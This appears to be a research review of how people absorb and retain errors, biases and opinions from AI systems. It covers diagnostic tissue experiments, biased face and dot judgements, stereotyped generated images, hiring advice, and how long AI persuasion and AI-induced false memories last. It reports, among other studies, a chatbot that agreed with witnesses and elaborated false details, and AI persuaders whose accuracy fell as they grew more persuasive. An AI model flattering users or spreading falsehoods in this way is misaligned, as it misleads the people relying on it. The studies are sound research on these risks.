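If people kept making the error only because they hadn't yet started looking properly again, their errors should have become rarer during the unaided phase. Vicente and Matute used this argument against the attention explanation, because errors did not fall significantly in Experiment 3 of their 2023 paper. That is the only tissue experiment with enough critical samples to compare an early and a late part of the unaided phase. This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The experiment may have missed a real fall, and the phase had only 40 samples, so attention might have needed longer to recover. Errors could also fall under the learned-threshold explanation, because people could gradually relearn the right threshold.

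The other hard samples are more informative, because a 60/40 sample is about as difficult as a 40/60 sample and someone who isn't looking closely should get both wrong more often. But in Experiment 3 of 2023, once the AI was off, people who had used it made slightly fewer errors on the 60/40 samples than people who hadn't. The same was true in Experiment 2 (2% against 3%). In the third experiment of 2026, Vicente and Matute had the AI mislabel the 60/40 samples instead, so the 40/60 samples are the comparison. Unwarned participants who had used the AI misjudged 6% of these, and the control group 13%. These differences may be due to chance, but poor attention would have produced differences in the opposite direction.

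The 50/50 samples are also hard to explain by attention. They have no right answer, so a person who looks at one carelessly has no reason to choose the AI's category in particular. Careless people may fall back on whatever answer they have come to expect, but this assumes that the AI taught them to expect "positive", which is most of what the learned threshold was supposed to explain.

Attention probably does matter while people are using the AI. Vicente and Matute suggest that people checked the samples less as they got used to the labels, which would explain why errors increased during the assisted phase. Once the labels were gone in Experiment 2, the error rate roughly halved over the next five critical samples, so many people seem to have gone back to checking the samples themselves almost at once.

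### Whether trusting the AI was reasonable

In the third experiment of 2026, participants who had used the AI without a warning and had noticed errors estimated that it was wrong about 19% of the time, while the true figure was 16.7%. If they thought any given label had an 81% chance of being right, the odds in its favour were about four to one. By the formula above, with all exponents at 1 and no prior expectation either way, such a person should follow the label over their own judgement by eye only if they believe that judgement is right less than about 81% of the time on that kind of sample.

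The control group was right on 96% of the critical samples in the first phase, so following the AI would have been a mistake for anyone who knew how well people do on this task. Participants didn't know that, and an unsure person could reasonably have followed it. Assuming that the AI was as good on hard samples as on easy ones would have been less reasonable, because it was right on every easy sample but only half of the hard ones.

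People could estimate the AI's overall error rate well and still copy its error. In the first experiment of 2026, students who had received no information about the AI's accuracy put its error rate at 22%, which was closer to the truth than the estimates of the two groups who had received such information. They still misclassified 19% of the 40/60 samples after the AI was switched off.

Medical students who thought the AI was more accurate tended to make more errors in the unaided phase (a correlation of 0.61). But they rated the AI after finishing the task, and someone who has adopted its rule will naturally think it was accurate, because its answers match their own. In Experiment 3 of the 2023 paper, where the AI was wrong more often, the correlation was only 0.06. Trust may contribute to carryover, but these correlations can't show that it does.

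### Telling people afterwards that the AI was wrong

The direct test would be to tell people, after the assisted phase, that the AI had mislabelled the samples with slightly more light cells than dark. If people kept making the error only because they trusted the AI, they should then stop. None of the tissue experiments did this.

The closest evidence comes from written arguments. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 people in total. In the second, most participants read an article defending trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. The article contained seven misleading arguments generated by ChatGPT, some with invented experts and statistics. A control group read only three neutral statements about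 economics. After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone rated their agreement with seven claims about the policy from 0 to 10.

Straight after the article, the researchers told one group that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading and that its evidence was largely incorrect. The researchers also summarised common criticisms of the theory. This correction reduced agreement with the claims by 0.36 standard deviations, but the group still agreed more than the control group did.

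About 57% of the article's influence remained after the correction, according to an estimate from the published test statistics. When groups are about equal in size, the difference between two averages is proportional to the square root of the F statistic. F was 37.5 for the uncorrected article against the control group and 12.1 for the corrected article, and √12.1 / √37.5 is about 0.57. Another group got no correction but read a passage beforehand about how AI systems fabricate evidence. By the same calculation, about 70% of the influence remained in that group, and the reduction was not statistically significant. When people had both the passage and the correction, about 24% remained. Spearing and colleagues say the combination eliminated the influence entirely, but they found only that the remaining influence was not significantly different from zero.

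These results don't fit well with an explanation based purely on trust in the AI. The passage lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information, but on its own it didn't significantly change how much they relied on the article. Naming ChatGPT rather than a human as the article's author also made no significant difference. People seem to have been persuaded more by the arguments than by their supposed author.

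Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, in which information that people first believed keeps affecting them after a clear retraction. The definition in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026) includes effects on memory, reasoning and decisions. One explanation is that people reason from a mental model of the situation, and a retraction updates only part of it. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) reports evidence for this explanation from a test in which 435 people read a fictitious news report and its retraction, with sources of high or low credibility.

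*Did he or didn't he?* (2025) reports that studies of how people form impressions of others have had mixed results on whether retracted information lingers. One proposed reason is that it lingers only when it fits with what else people have learned.

A person could remember an AI's systematic error as a simple rule. In the tissue task, a threshold of 35% matches all 60 of the AI's labels, including the 50 correct ones. Telling that person only that ten labels were wrong would leave them without a rule, but reminding them that the majority colour decides would give them a replacement they had already practised before the AI appeared. The tissue error might therefore be easier to correct than a false belief about economics, for which Spearing and colleagues' participants had no simple replacement. The correction in that study also didn't answer each of the seven arguments, and Spearing and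 colleagues note that more detailed corrections tend to work better. An earlier meta-analysis they cite found an average effect of 0.82 standard deviations for corrections given afterwards, more than twice the effect in their study.

### Repeating one's own answers

People who follow an AI's advice also give its answer themselves, which may affect them separately from seeing the advice. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments with 2,582 people, in which participants wrote about social questions while an AI offered slanted suggestions for completing their sentences. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that their attitudes shifted more than those of people given ready-made arguments, and that warning them about the slant afterwards didn't prevent the shift. The researchers think this happens because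 people are in effect writing the biased views themselves.

This can't be necessary in every case, though. Spearing and colleagues' participants wrote nothing in favour of trickle-down economics before the correction, and the article still influenced them. The medical students' 50/50 answers don't fit well with pure repetition either. While using the AI, they gave its wrong answer to 35% of the 40/60 samples. Even if that habit had carried over completely to the 50/50 samples, and they had otherwise answered like the control group, they would have chosen the AI's category about 60% of the time, not the 76% observed.

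A cleaner experiment would compare a group that only watched the AI label the samples with a group that had to answer each time. Asking people to answer before they see the AI's response also helps. Glickman and Sharot did this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Since they mostly kept their own answers, a drift in their first answers towards the AI's would be hard to explain by habit alone.

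## Shifts in perception and social judgement after contact with a biased AI

In the face experiment by Glickman and Sharot, people's first answers drifted towards the AI's. Half of the groups of faces were sadder than the midpoint of the scale and half were happier. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants called 51% of the groups "more sad" in the first of six blocks and 61% in the last.

This was the last step in a chain from one group of people, through an AI, to another group. Glickman and Sharot also ran experiments on moving dots and on AI-generated pictures. The project had 1,401 participants, more than half of them in supplementary experiments. In the face and dot experiments, people gave their own judgements between AI answers, while they were still using the AI. Only the picture experiment collected judgements after people had finished seeing the AI's output, so it is the only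 direct test of carryover among the three.

### How the AI enlarged a small human error

First, 50 people working without an AI each judged 100 groups of faces, seeing each group for half a second. They answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time, a small but significant error (0.34 standard deviations). Most of the error came early, as the figure fell from 56.7% in the first quarter of the session to 51.9% afterwards.

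Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition neural network on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of 300 new groups of faces as "more sad". To find out why the error had grown from 3 points to 15, they trained the same kind of network on other sets of labels.

| Labels used in training | Labels that were correct | Excess of "more sad" in the labels | Excess in the network's answers |
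|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| True answers with a few switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers, slightly more of them "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The noisier the labels, the more the network exaggerated the error. The last row is the easiest to explain. If the labels have nothing to do with the faces and 53% of them are "more sad", a network that always answers "more sad" will match 53% of them. A network that gave that answer at random 53% of the time would match only 50.2% (0.53² + 0.47²). Training therefore favours always answering "more sad".

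Part of the growth in the third row could come from the network being more consistent than people. People may share a slightly shifted threshold and add a lot of random noise to it. If so, and if both the noise and the emotion of the groups follow bell curves, people's accuracy of 63% implies that a judge with the same threshold but no noise would answer "more sad" about 58% of the time. But that judge would also be right about 92% of the time, and the network was right only 66% of the time, so it was still noisy. The rest of the growth probably came from the network giving the more common answer when the faces gave little indication of the right one.

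### What the next group learned

A new group of 50 people began with 150 trials alone. They also leaned slightly towards "more sad" at first (52.2%) and lost that lean after the first block, averaging 49.2%. They then did 300 trials with the AI and could revise their answers after seeing the AI's. Their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time over this whole phase, compared with 49.9% when they had worked alone, a rise of 0.84 standard deviations. By the last block, their rate had moved about three-quarters of the way from its starting level to the AI's.

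So the AI brought back an error that people had stopped making. They can't have been copying its answer about the group of faces in front of them, because they hadn't seen it yet. But this isn't carryover either, because the AI was still in use. Participants knew its answer was about to appear and could earn a bonus for good performance, so some may have tried to guess it. They would have no reason to do that once the AI was switched off. A final block without the AI, like the one in Vicente and Matute's study, would have shown how much of the shift remained.

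The experiment also covers only one cycle of the "feedback loop" in the paper's title. Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but they did not train a second AI on the new group's answers. The people who worked with the AI ended up less biased than it was, so all of the amplification happened when the AI was trained. A second cycle might amplify the error again, depending on how the next AI is trained, but a network trained on cleaner labels might add very little.

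### Human and AI influence compared

Glickman and Sharot repeated the chain with people in place of the AI. Fifty people studied 100 groups of faces along with earlier participants' answers, then judged ten new groups alone. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate among the people whose answers they had studied. When another 50 people saw this group's answers, the share of "more sad" among their own first answers rose only from 50.6% to 51.5%.

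That doesn't show that an AI influences people more than an equally biased person would, because the human answers contained only about a third as much error as the AI's. Two more groups of 50 help to separate the effect of the answers' content from that of their supposed source. One group saw the AI's answers but believed they came from a person, while the other saw people's answers but believed they came from an AI.

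| Answers came from | Participants were told | Rise in "more sad" first answers | Answers changed after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| AI | Person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Person | 0.9 points | 11% |

The source's label greatly affected how often people changed their answers, but its effect on their first answers was less certain. In both pairs of groups, error in the first answers rose more when people thought they were dealing with an AI, but the overall difference was not significant. The label's only significant effect on first answers was that error grew faster over the blocks when the source was labelled as an AI (p = 0.026). The content had a clearer effect (p = 0.002).

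The third group gave way almost as often as the first but shifted far less. It also had less to learn, because by its last block it was answering "more sad" 54.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as the people whose answers it was seeing. Its smaller shift therefore doesn't show that people can defer to a source without learning much from it. The four groups do show that trust in AI can't be the whole explanation, because people also picked up the AI's error when they thought it was a person's. No group saw answers from a person as biased as the AI, which a fair comparison of the two would need.

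### Constant and random errors in judging moving dots

In the second experiment, people started with no noticeable error for the AI to enlarge. The 120 participants watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage were moving from left to right. After 30 trials alone, they worked with three algorithms for 30 trials each, in varying order. One algorithm was always right. Another was too high by an average of 25 points. The third was also off by about 25 points on average, but was sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

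On each trial, people made their estimate, decided how much weight to give the algorithm in a joint answer, and only then saw the algorithm's answer. As with the faces, when they made each estimate they had seen the AI's answers only from earlier trials.

People overestimated by 2.7 points while working with the biased algorithm, compared with 0.6 points when alone (a difference of 0.28 standard deviations). With the scattered algorithm they overestimated by 1.2 points, which was not significantly different from working alone. The two algorithms were equally inaccurate, but the one whose error always went the same way shifted people's judgement more. The shift was small, about 8% of the algorithm's own error. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks. Their bias averaged 5 points and grew by about one point per block.

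As in Benk and Miller's word puzzles, the shift did not show up in overall accuracy. People's errors, regardless of direction, averaged 15.0 points when they worked alone and 14.7 points with the biased algorithm.

With the accurate algorithm, people's own estimates improved, and their average error fell to 13.5 points. Practice may explain some of this, since everyone worked alone first. But errors were also smaller than with the other two algorithms, which people met equally late on average, and practice can't easily explain that difference. In another follow-up, 50 people worked only with the accurate algorithm for five blocks and reduced their error by 3.6 points. There was no control group, so it is unclear how much of that was practice. The same kind of exposure that biases people's judgement can apparently also make it more accurate.

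The shift people picked up from the biased algorithm may have faded within 30 trials, though Glickman and Sharot don't discuss this. In two of the three block orders, people used the scattered algorithm straight after the biased one. If they had kept their whole shift, the average overestimate with the scattered algorithm should have been about 2.0 points (assuming equal numbers in each order), but it was 1.2. This is weak evidence, because the difference is small and the researchers had told people to expect a new algorithm, whose scattered answers may have helped to correct them. The data are online, so anyone could compare the orders directly.

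### Whether people notice the influence

At the end of the dot experiment, participants rated how much each algorithm had influenced their responses on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the accurate algorithm as more influential than the biased one, by 0.57 standard deviations. Glickman and Sharot calculate that the two had been equally influential and conclude that people underestimated the biased algorithm's effect.

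The calculation is shaky because it compares a gain in accuracy with an increase in bias, which have no natural common unit. One of the two methods also divides by people's initial bias, which was close to zero on average. Finding no significant difference between the two influences doesn't show that they were equal. Some participants may also have been reporting how much weight they chose to give each algorithm in the joint answer, which is a different kind of influence.

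A simpler comparison in the same data supports the conclusion better. People rated the biased and scattered algorithms as about equally influential, although the biased one had shifted their estimates further in one direction, so they don't seem to have noticed the shift.

### Judgements made after AI-generated images are gone

For the third experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photographs of a financial manager. White men appeared in 85% of the images, although men of any race make up about 44% of financial managers in the United States.

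One hundred participants first completed 100 trials. In each trial, they saw six real faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. Half of the participants then saw 100 sets of three AI-generated images of financial managers, for 1.5 seconds per set, while the other half, the control group, saw abstract patterns. Everyone then repeated the first task, with no AI images on the screen.

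The group that saw the managers chose the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing them and 38.2% afterwards. The control group chose him 28.4% of the time before and 27.3% afterwards. The two changes differ by 7 points, or 0.46 standard deviations, with a 95% range of roughly 1 to 13 points. A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave the same result.

This counts as carryover because the influence outlasted the images, at least for one more task. The share retained can't be calculated, because nobody made a choice while the images were on screen. It's also unclear whether the change was an error, since no choice among six strangers is correct, as Glickman and Sharot acknowledge. Some participants may have guessed what the study was about, because they saw 300 pictures of financial managers and were then asked the same question again. The control group saw no images of people,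 so the experiment can't show that AI contributed to the effect. Three hundred ordinary photographs with the same mix of people might have had the same effect.

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports four survey experiments in which people looked at six AI-generated images and then estimated a percentage. The questions were how many people in a given job are White, how many are men, how many Middle Eastern men have beards and how many Middle Eastern women cover their heads. Separate groups of 135 people answered without seeing any images.

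Images that all fitted the stereotype raised people's estimates on every question except the one about race in a given job, while more varied images lowered them on all four. Whether the researchers said the images came from an AI or an artist made no significant difference. A higher estimate isn't necessarily a worse one, however, and someone who has just looked at six bearded men may briefly give a higher number without having changed their mind.

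The largest of these studies found no harmful effect. Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, tested 1,881 people in three studies. Participants chose prompts from a list, such as "physicist" or "nurse", and saw four Stable Diffusion images for each of 12 occupations. Depending on the group, the images matched gender stereotypes, reversed them or showed men and women equally often. A comparison group saw only objects. Everyone then took an implicit association test, which measures how strongly people connect two ideas, here men and brilliance, by how quickly they sort words.

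People who had seen only stereotyped images did not connect men with brilliance more strongly than the comparison group did. Their scores were slightly lower, and the upper end of the 95% range was an increase of about 0.16 standard deviations. Their stated beliefs didn't change significantly either.

Sim and colleagues suggest that 48 images may be too few to strengthen an association that people already hold. But AlDahoul and colleagues found effects with only six images, so the amount of exposure is probably not the full explanation. The type of question may matter more. AlDahoul and colleagues, like Glickman and Sharot, asked about exactly what the images had shown, such as who does a job or who has a beard. Sim and colleagues tested a broader idea that the images only implied. Pictures may readily change people's impression of who works as a physicist but have much less effect on their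 ideas about who is brilliant. Asking people both kinds of question after the same images would test this.

In Study 1, images that reversed the stereotypes appeared to weaken the association by 0.29 standard deviations. Against the same comparison group, the effect was 0.13 in Study 2 and −0.08 in Study 3. The average weighted by study size is about 0.11, with a 95% range from just below zero to 0.23, so the images may have had a small benefit or none. Sim and colleagues wonder whether the volume of political news in early 2025 weakened the effect in Study 3, but they have no data that could test this.

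### Biased hiring advice

The same effect could occur in hiring, where a recruiter may screen some applications with an AI and others without one. Sim and colleagues cite an earlier study by Vlasceanu and Amodio, in which people who had seen stereotyped image-search results for an occupation favoured men more in hiring decisions. However, that study showed people pictures rather than recommendations about candidates.

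In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose three of five candidates for a job, usually with advice from a simulated AI that favoured one racial group to some degree. Without advice, people chose mostly White candidates for high-status jobs about half the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only candidates from the other group. In some conditions, even people who thought the recommendations were poor shifted their choices towards them.

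These effects came from advice that people could see as they chose. The only trial without advice always came first, so it could not measure anything people had learned from the AI. Moving that trial to the end for half the participants would have let the study test for carryover.

The existing data might still contain a partial test. Each participant did one trial with balanced advice, in which the AI recommended one candidate from each group. The three trials with advice came in random order, so many people reached the balanced trial after one or two biased ones. For participants filling high-status jobs, the AI favoured the same group in both biased trials. If that bias carried over, participants who had just seen advice favouring White candidates should have chosen more of them on the balanced trial than participants who had seen the opposite advice. The published averages combine the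 two directions, so any effects would tend to cancel out. Wilson and colleagues have released the data, and analysing these two sets of participants separately would show whether their choices differed.

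## How long opinions and memories changed by an AI last

Vicente and Matute tested for carryover within minutes of switching the AI off. Researchers who study persuasion and memory have waited from a week to ten months before questioning people again. Most of them studied opinions, factual beliefs or recollections, which differ considerably from a rule for sorting tissue samples, but their follow-ups are the best available evidence of how an AI's influence fades over time.

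These researchers usually take their first measurement just after a conversation with an AI. The share remaining is the gap between the exposed group and the comparison group at the follow-up, divided by the same gap straight after the conversation. It differs from the share retained, which divides by the gap measured while the AI was still giving advice. If half of an AI's influence on someone disappeared as soon as the AI was switched off, and the other half lasted for a year, the share retained after that year would be 50% and the share remaining would be 100%.

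### Corrected misconceptions after two months

For *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) recruited 375 people who believed at least one common myth about psychology, such as that we use only 10% of our brains. Each person rated 16 statements from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) and explained why they believed the one they had rated highest. The researchers then split them into three groups of 125. People in the first group had a three-round conversation with Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which received their explanation and argued against the myth. The second group read a textbook-style passage of similar length on the same subject. The third chatted with the AI about something neutral, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats.

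Everyone rated the statements again straight afterwards, after 10 days and after two months. The table gives the average belief in the chosen myth among people who completed every test.

| Group | Before | Straight after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI argued against the myth | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Neutral chat | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

In their reanalysis, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found that the gap between the AI group and the neutral group was 36.6 points at first, 29.6 after 10 days and 20.8 after two months. So 81% of the initial gap remained after 10 days, and 57% after two months.

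The neutral group's drift accounted for most of the narrowing over the two months. In the table's averages, belief in the AI group did not recover at all during the first 10 days, so all of the early narrowing came from the neutral group. Between 10 days and two months, the AI group regained about 7 points and the neutral group lost about 2, so roughly three-quarters of the later narrowing came from people in the AI group drifting back towards the myth, which a study that stopped at 10 days would have missed.

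How much of the effect lasts also depends on which groups are compared. The textbook readers kept 47% of their advantage over the neutral group, calculated by subtracting one reanalysed gap from another. The AI group's advantage over the textbook readers went from 9.8 points to 12.9 and then 8.2, so 84% of it remained after two months.

Corbett and Tangen concluded that the AI and textbook groups had converged by then, because the difference was no longer statistically significant. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that the gap had barely changed. The original test used fewer people and corrected for multiple comparisons, both of which made significance harder to reach. However, the gap narrowed by an estimated 1.6 points, with a 95% range from widening by 5 points to narrowing by 8, so the AI might also have lost most of its advantage. The textbook was a fairly weak comparison, since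 its passages explained the science without stating that the myth was false.

In 2024, Thomas Costello's team used an AI to argue against conspiracy theories in conversations with more than two thousand people. Belief in the theories fell by about 20%. Corbett and Tangen, who took their method from that study, report that the effect persisted two months later.

### Political opinions after weeks and months

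Experiments on political persuasion usually concern questions without a right answer, so the AI changes people's opinions without making them more or less correct. The largest set, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about a political issue. The researchers contacted people from the first of the three experiments again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained.

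*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports a higher figure. Conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for immigration shifted people's views by 0.363 scale points at first, and 0.206 points (57%) of that shift remained after five weeks. The published standard errors give a rough 95% range of 38% to 76% for the share remaining, so the two studies may not disagree. A video of a teacher explaining a personal reason for supporting the policy shifted views about as much as the chatbot did, both at first and after five weeks.

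*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. People discussed British policy questions by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a human (a member of the public, a champion debater or a professional canvasser). In September 2026, 5 to 10 months later (usually about 10), the researchers asked everyone for their views again, and 2,782 people replied, about two-thirds of those in the three studies of attitudes. The effect of talking to the AI had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9 (95% range 0.4 to 3.3), about 14% of its original size.

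The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and Wagner's team note that the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, 14% against 5%. But the 95% range for the humans runs from below zero to 1.9 points, about a quarter of their original effect, so the follow-up doesn't show whether AI or human persuasion fades faster. The researchers also had not preregistered the follow-up.

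The AI's effect on donations lasted less well than its effect on opinions. In another experiment in the same project, the AI persuaded people to give Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group gave. About four and a half months later, the participants received another £1, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

An older result suggests that some effects vanish much sooner. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on that model, describes tests of how much its voice version changed the hypothetical party preferences of more than 3,800 Americans. The AI's conversations initially had 65% of the effect of human ones. A week later, the effect was 0.8% for the AI's conversations and −0.72% for its audio clips. Hardly any effect seems to have remained, but the share can't be calculated because OpenAI did not give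 the immediate effects in the same units.

### Opinions picked up while writing

People who write with a biased assistant may not realise that anyone is trying to persuade them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, and these suggestions changed both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

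Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran the two experiments on slanted writing suggestions described earlier. The experiments covered questions such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. They too measured attitudes in a survey after the task, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. The suggestions had stopped by then, so the shift is carryover. But in both projects the survey came straight after the writing, so the results can't show whether the new opinion lasted until the next day.

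Opinions changed by an AI could plausibly either last or fade. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people writing with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but that the assistant determined which ideas they saw. If people come to regard those ideas as their own, the change might outlast one produced by open argument. But the assistant may only have brought one side of the question to mind, in which case the other side could return as soon as people thought about something else. Asking the same people again after a month would help distinguish these possibilities, and would take little work compared with the original experiments.

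### False memories after a week

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested an AI that was plainly wrong. They showed 200 people a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery. Three groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions about it, five of which contained something false. One question mentioned the place "where the robbers dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

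One group answered these questions in an online survey, and another answered them in a chat with a scripted chatbot. A third group answered them in a chat with a language model, which agreed with their answers and elaborated on the false details. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then took a memory test and repeated it a week later.

Immediately after talking to the language model, people had an average of 1.82 false memories out of a possible five, compared with 0.54 in the control group. A week later, the averages were 1.84 and 1.02. The average barely changed among people who had talked to the model, and Chan and colleagues conclude that the false memories remained constant. However, the difference between the groups fell from 1.28 to 0.82, leaving 64% of the original difference.

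As with the psychology myths, the gap narrowed because the comparison group's results changed. Its members had probably forgotten parts of the video and begun to guess. The other groups would have forgotten things too, so they would probably have made some of their errors after a week even without misleading questions. The 0.82 is therefore the better measure of the interview's effect, though a court would care about the 1.84, which measures how wrong the witness is.

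Some of that contribution came from the misleading questions rather than the AI. The online survey, which asked the same questions, produced 0.54 extra false memories at first and 0.44 a week later. The language model added another 0.74 at first and 0.38 after a week. So the extra effect of a chatbot that agreed with people roughly halved, while the effect of the misleading questions fell much less.

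All of these shares are imprecise. If each of the four groups had 50 people, the published standard deviations give a rough 95% range of 23% to 105% for the 64% figure, and chance could explain the remaining 0.38 (p ≈ 0.09). After a week, people's confidence in their false memories was still higher in the language-model group than in the control group, but no longer significantly higher in the other two groups.

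### The durations together

| What changed | Was the AI right? | Delay | Share remaining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False memories of a robbery | No | 1 week | 64% | Chan and colleagues |
| Belief in a psychology myth | Yes | 10 days | 81% | Corbett and Tangen, reanalysed |
| The same belief | Yes | 2 months | 57% | The same |
| Opinions on many political issues | No single right answer | 1 month | 36–42% | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
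| Views on immigration | No single right answer | 5 weeks | 57% | *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* |
| Opinions on British policies | No single right answer | 5–10 months | 14% | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |
| Donations to a charity | Not applicable | 4.5 months | None detected | The same |

Every row except donations shows some effect after the delay. A change that an AI makes in one conversation of a few minutes can therefore last for weeks, and occasionally for most of a year, although most of the effect has faded by then.

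The rate of loss does not seem to be constant. GPT-4o's effect on political opinions shrank by about 60% in a month. If it had kept losing 60% of what was left each month, only about 1% would have remained after five months and practically nothing after ten. The 2026 follow-up found 14% remaining, and even the lower end of its range is 3%. The simplest explanation is that people lose most of the change early and keep a small remainder for a long time. But the two figures come from different experiments, with different AI models, issues and conversations, so some of the difference may not be due to time. Either way, a share measured after a week or a month is a poor basis for calculating what will be left after a year.

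### Whether false content lasts as long as true content

The table isn't enough to answer this question, because its only row for plainly false content is about memory of a video, while its rows for true content are about facts of psychology. A fair test would have the same AI argue for and against the same claim, then measure people's beliefs again later.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured how talking to an AI changed people's beliefs, but not whether the changes lasted. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between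 the sizes of these effects was not significant, which suggests that false content can initially be about as persuasive as true content.

For ethical reasons, the researchers corrected the false beliefs in the same session. They told people that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is a much more complete reversal than Spearing and colleagues achieved by correcting the article on trickle-down economics, possibly because the AI answered each false claim individually. It shows that people can abandon a false belief they acquired minutes earlier. Costello and colleagues did not test people again, so it is unknown whether the correction lasted. If it faded faster than the false belief, the belief could come back.

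People have little ability to recognize false claims, which is a reason to expect those claims to last as well as true ones. In the 2026 persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship with whether people felt that the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion.

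Over the following months, however, news reports, friends and teachers are more likely to contradict a false belief than a true one, at least on well-known subjects, so false beliefs should fade faster. This would not help a witness who never sees the video again, or a person checking cases whose true answers are never revealed.

The effects of true content can also fade. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reviews corrections that did not involve AI. Fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom still had a detectable effect after two weeks, but the effects of fact-checks about COVID-19 in the United States, Great Britain and Canada disappeared within weeks. Studies differ in topic and method, which could easily hide a difference in how long the effects of true and false content last.

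Existing data might allow a partial test. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each AI one of eight strategies, such as storytelling or giving many facts, and found that the more persuasive methods also tended to make the AI less accurate. They checked the AI's claims and questioned some people again after a month. Comparing what share of the effect remained for the more and less accurate strategies would show whether effects that relied on more false claims faded sooner. The strategies also differ in other ways, so this comparison would provide weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigned true and false arguments. The 2026 follow-up would be poorly suited to this test because its remaining effect was 1.9 points, and splitting that into two groups would leave almost nothing to compare.

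### From beliefs to diagnostic rules

The medical students made 25 extra errors per hundred critical tissue samples after the AI was switched off. About 14 of these would remain after two months if they faded like a corrected myth, or three or four after ten months if they faded like a political opinion. Neither figure is reliable, because a rule for judging cases differs from a belief in ways that could make it last longer or disappear sooner.

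A rule may be easier to keep than a large number of separate claims. In the 2026 persuasion study, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and people presumably forgot most of them. The students in the tissue study had to remember just one threshold, and they had practised using it. They were also unlikely to see it contradicted, because the disease was made up for the experiment.

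Beliefs may look more durable than rules because of how researchers test them. Corbett and Tangen gave people the same 16 statements every time. After 10 days, some participants may have repeated a rating they remembered, even if they no longer found the AI's argument convincing. People classifying new images in a diagnostic test have no earlier answer to repeat, so an equally strong change might seem to fade faster there.

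Beliefs and rules also differ in how far a change spreads. The conversations about psychology myths had no detectable effect on the other 15 statements at any of the three tests. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a four-week experiment in which talking to an AI made people more accurate about particular news items but no better at judging new ones on their own. The tissue error did spread to the 50/50 samples that the AI had never labelled. A person can apparently keep a corrected fact for months without learning any rule, so how long facts last is weak evidence about how long rules last.

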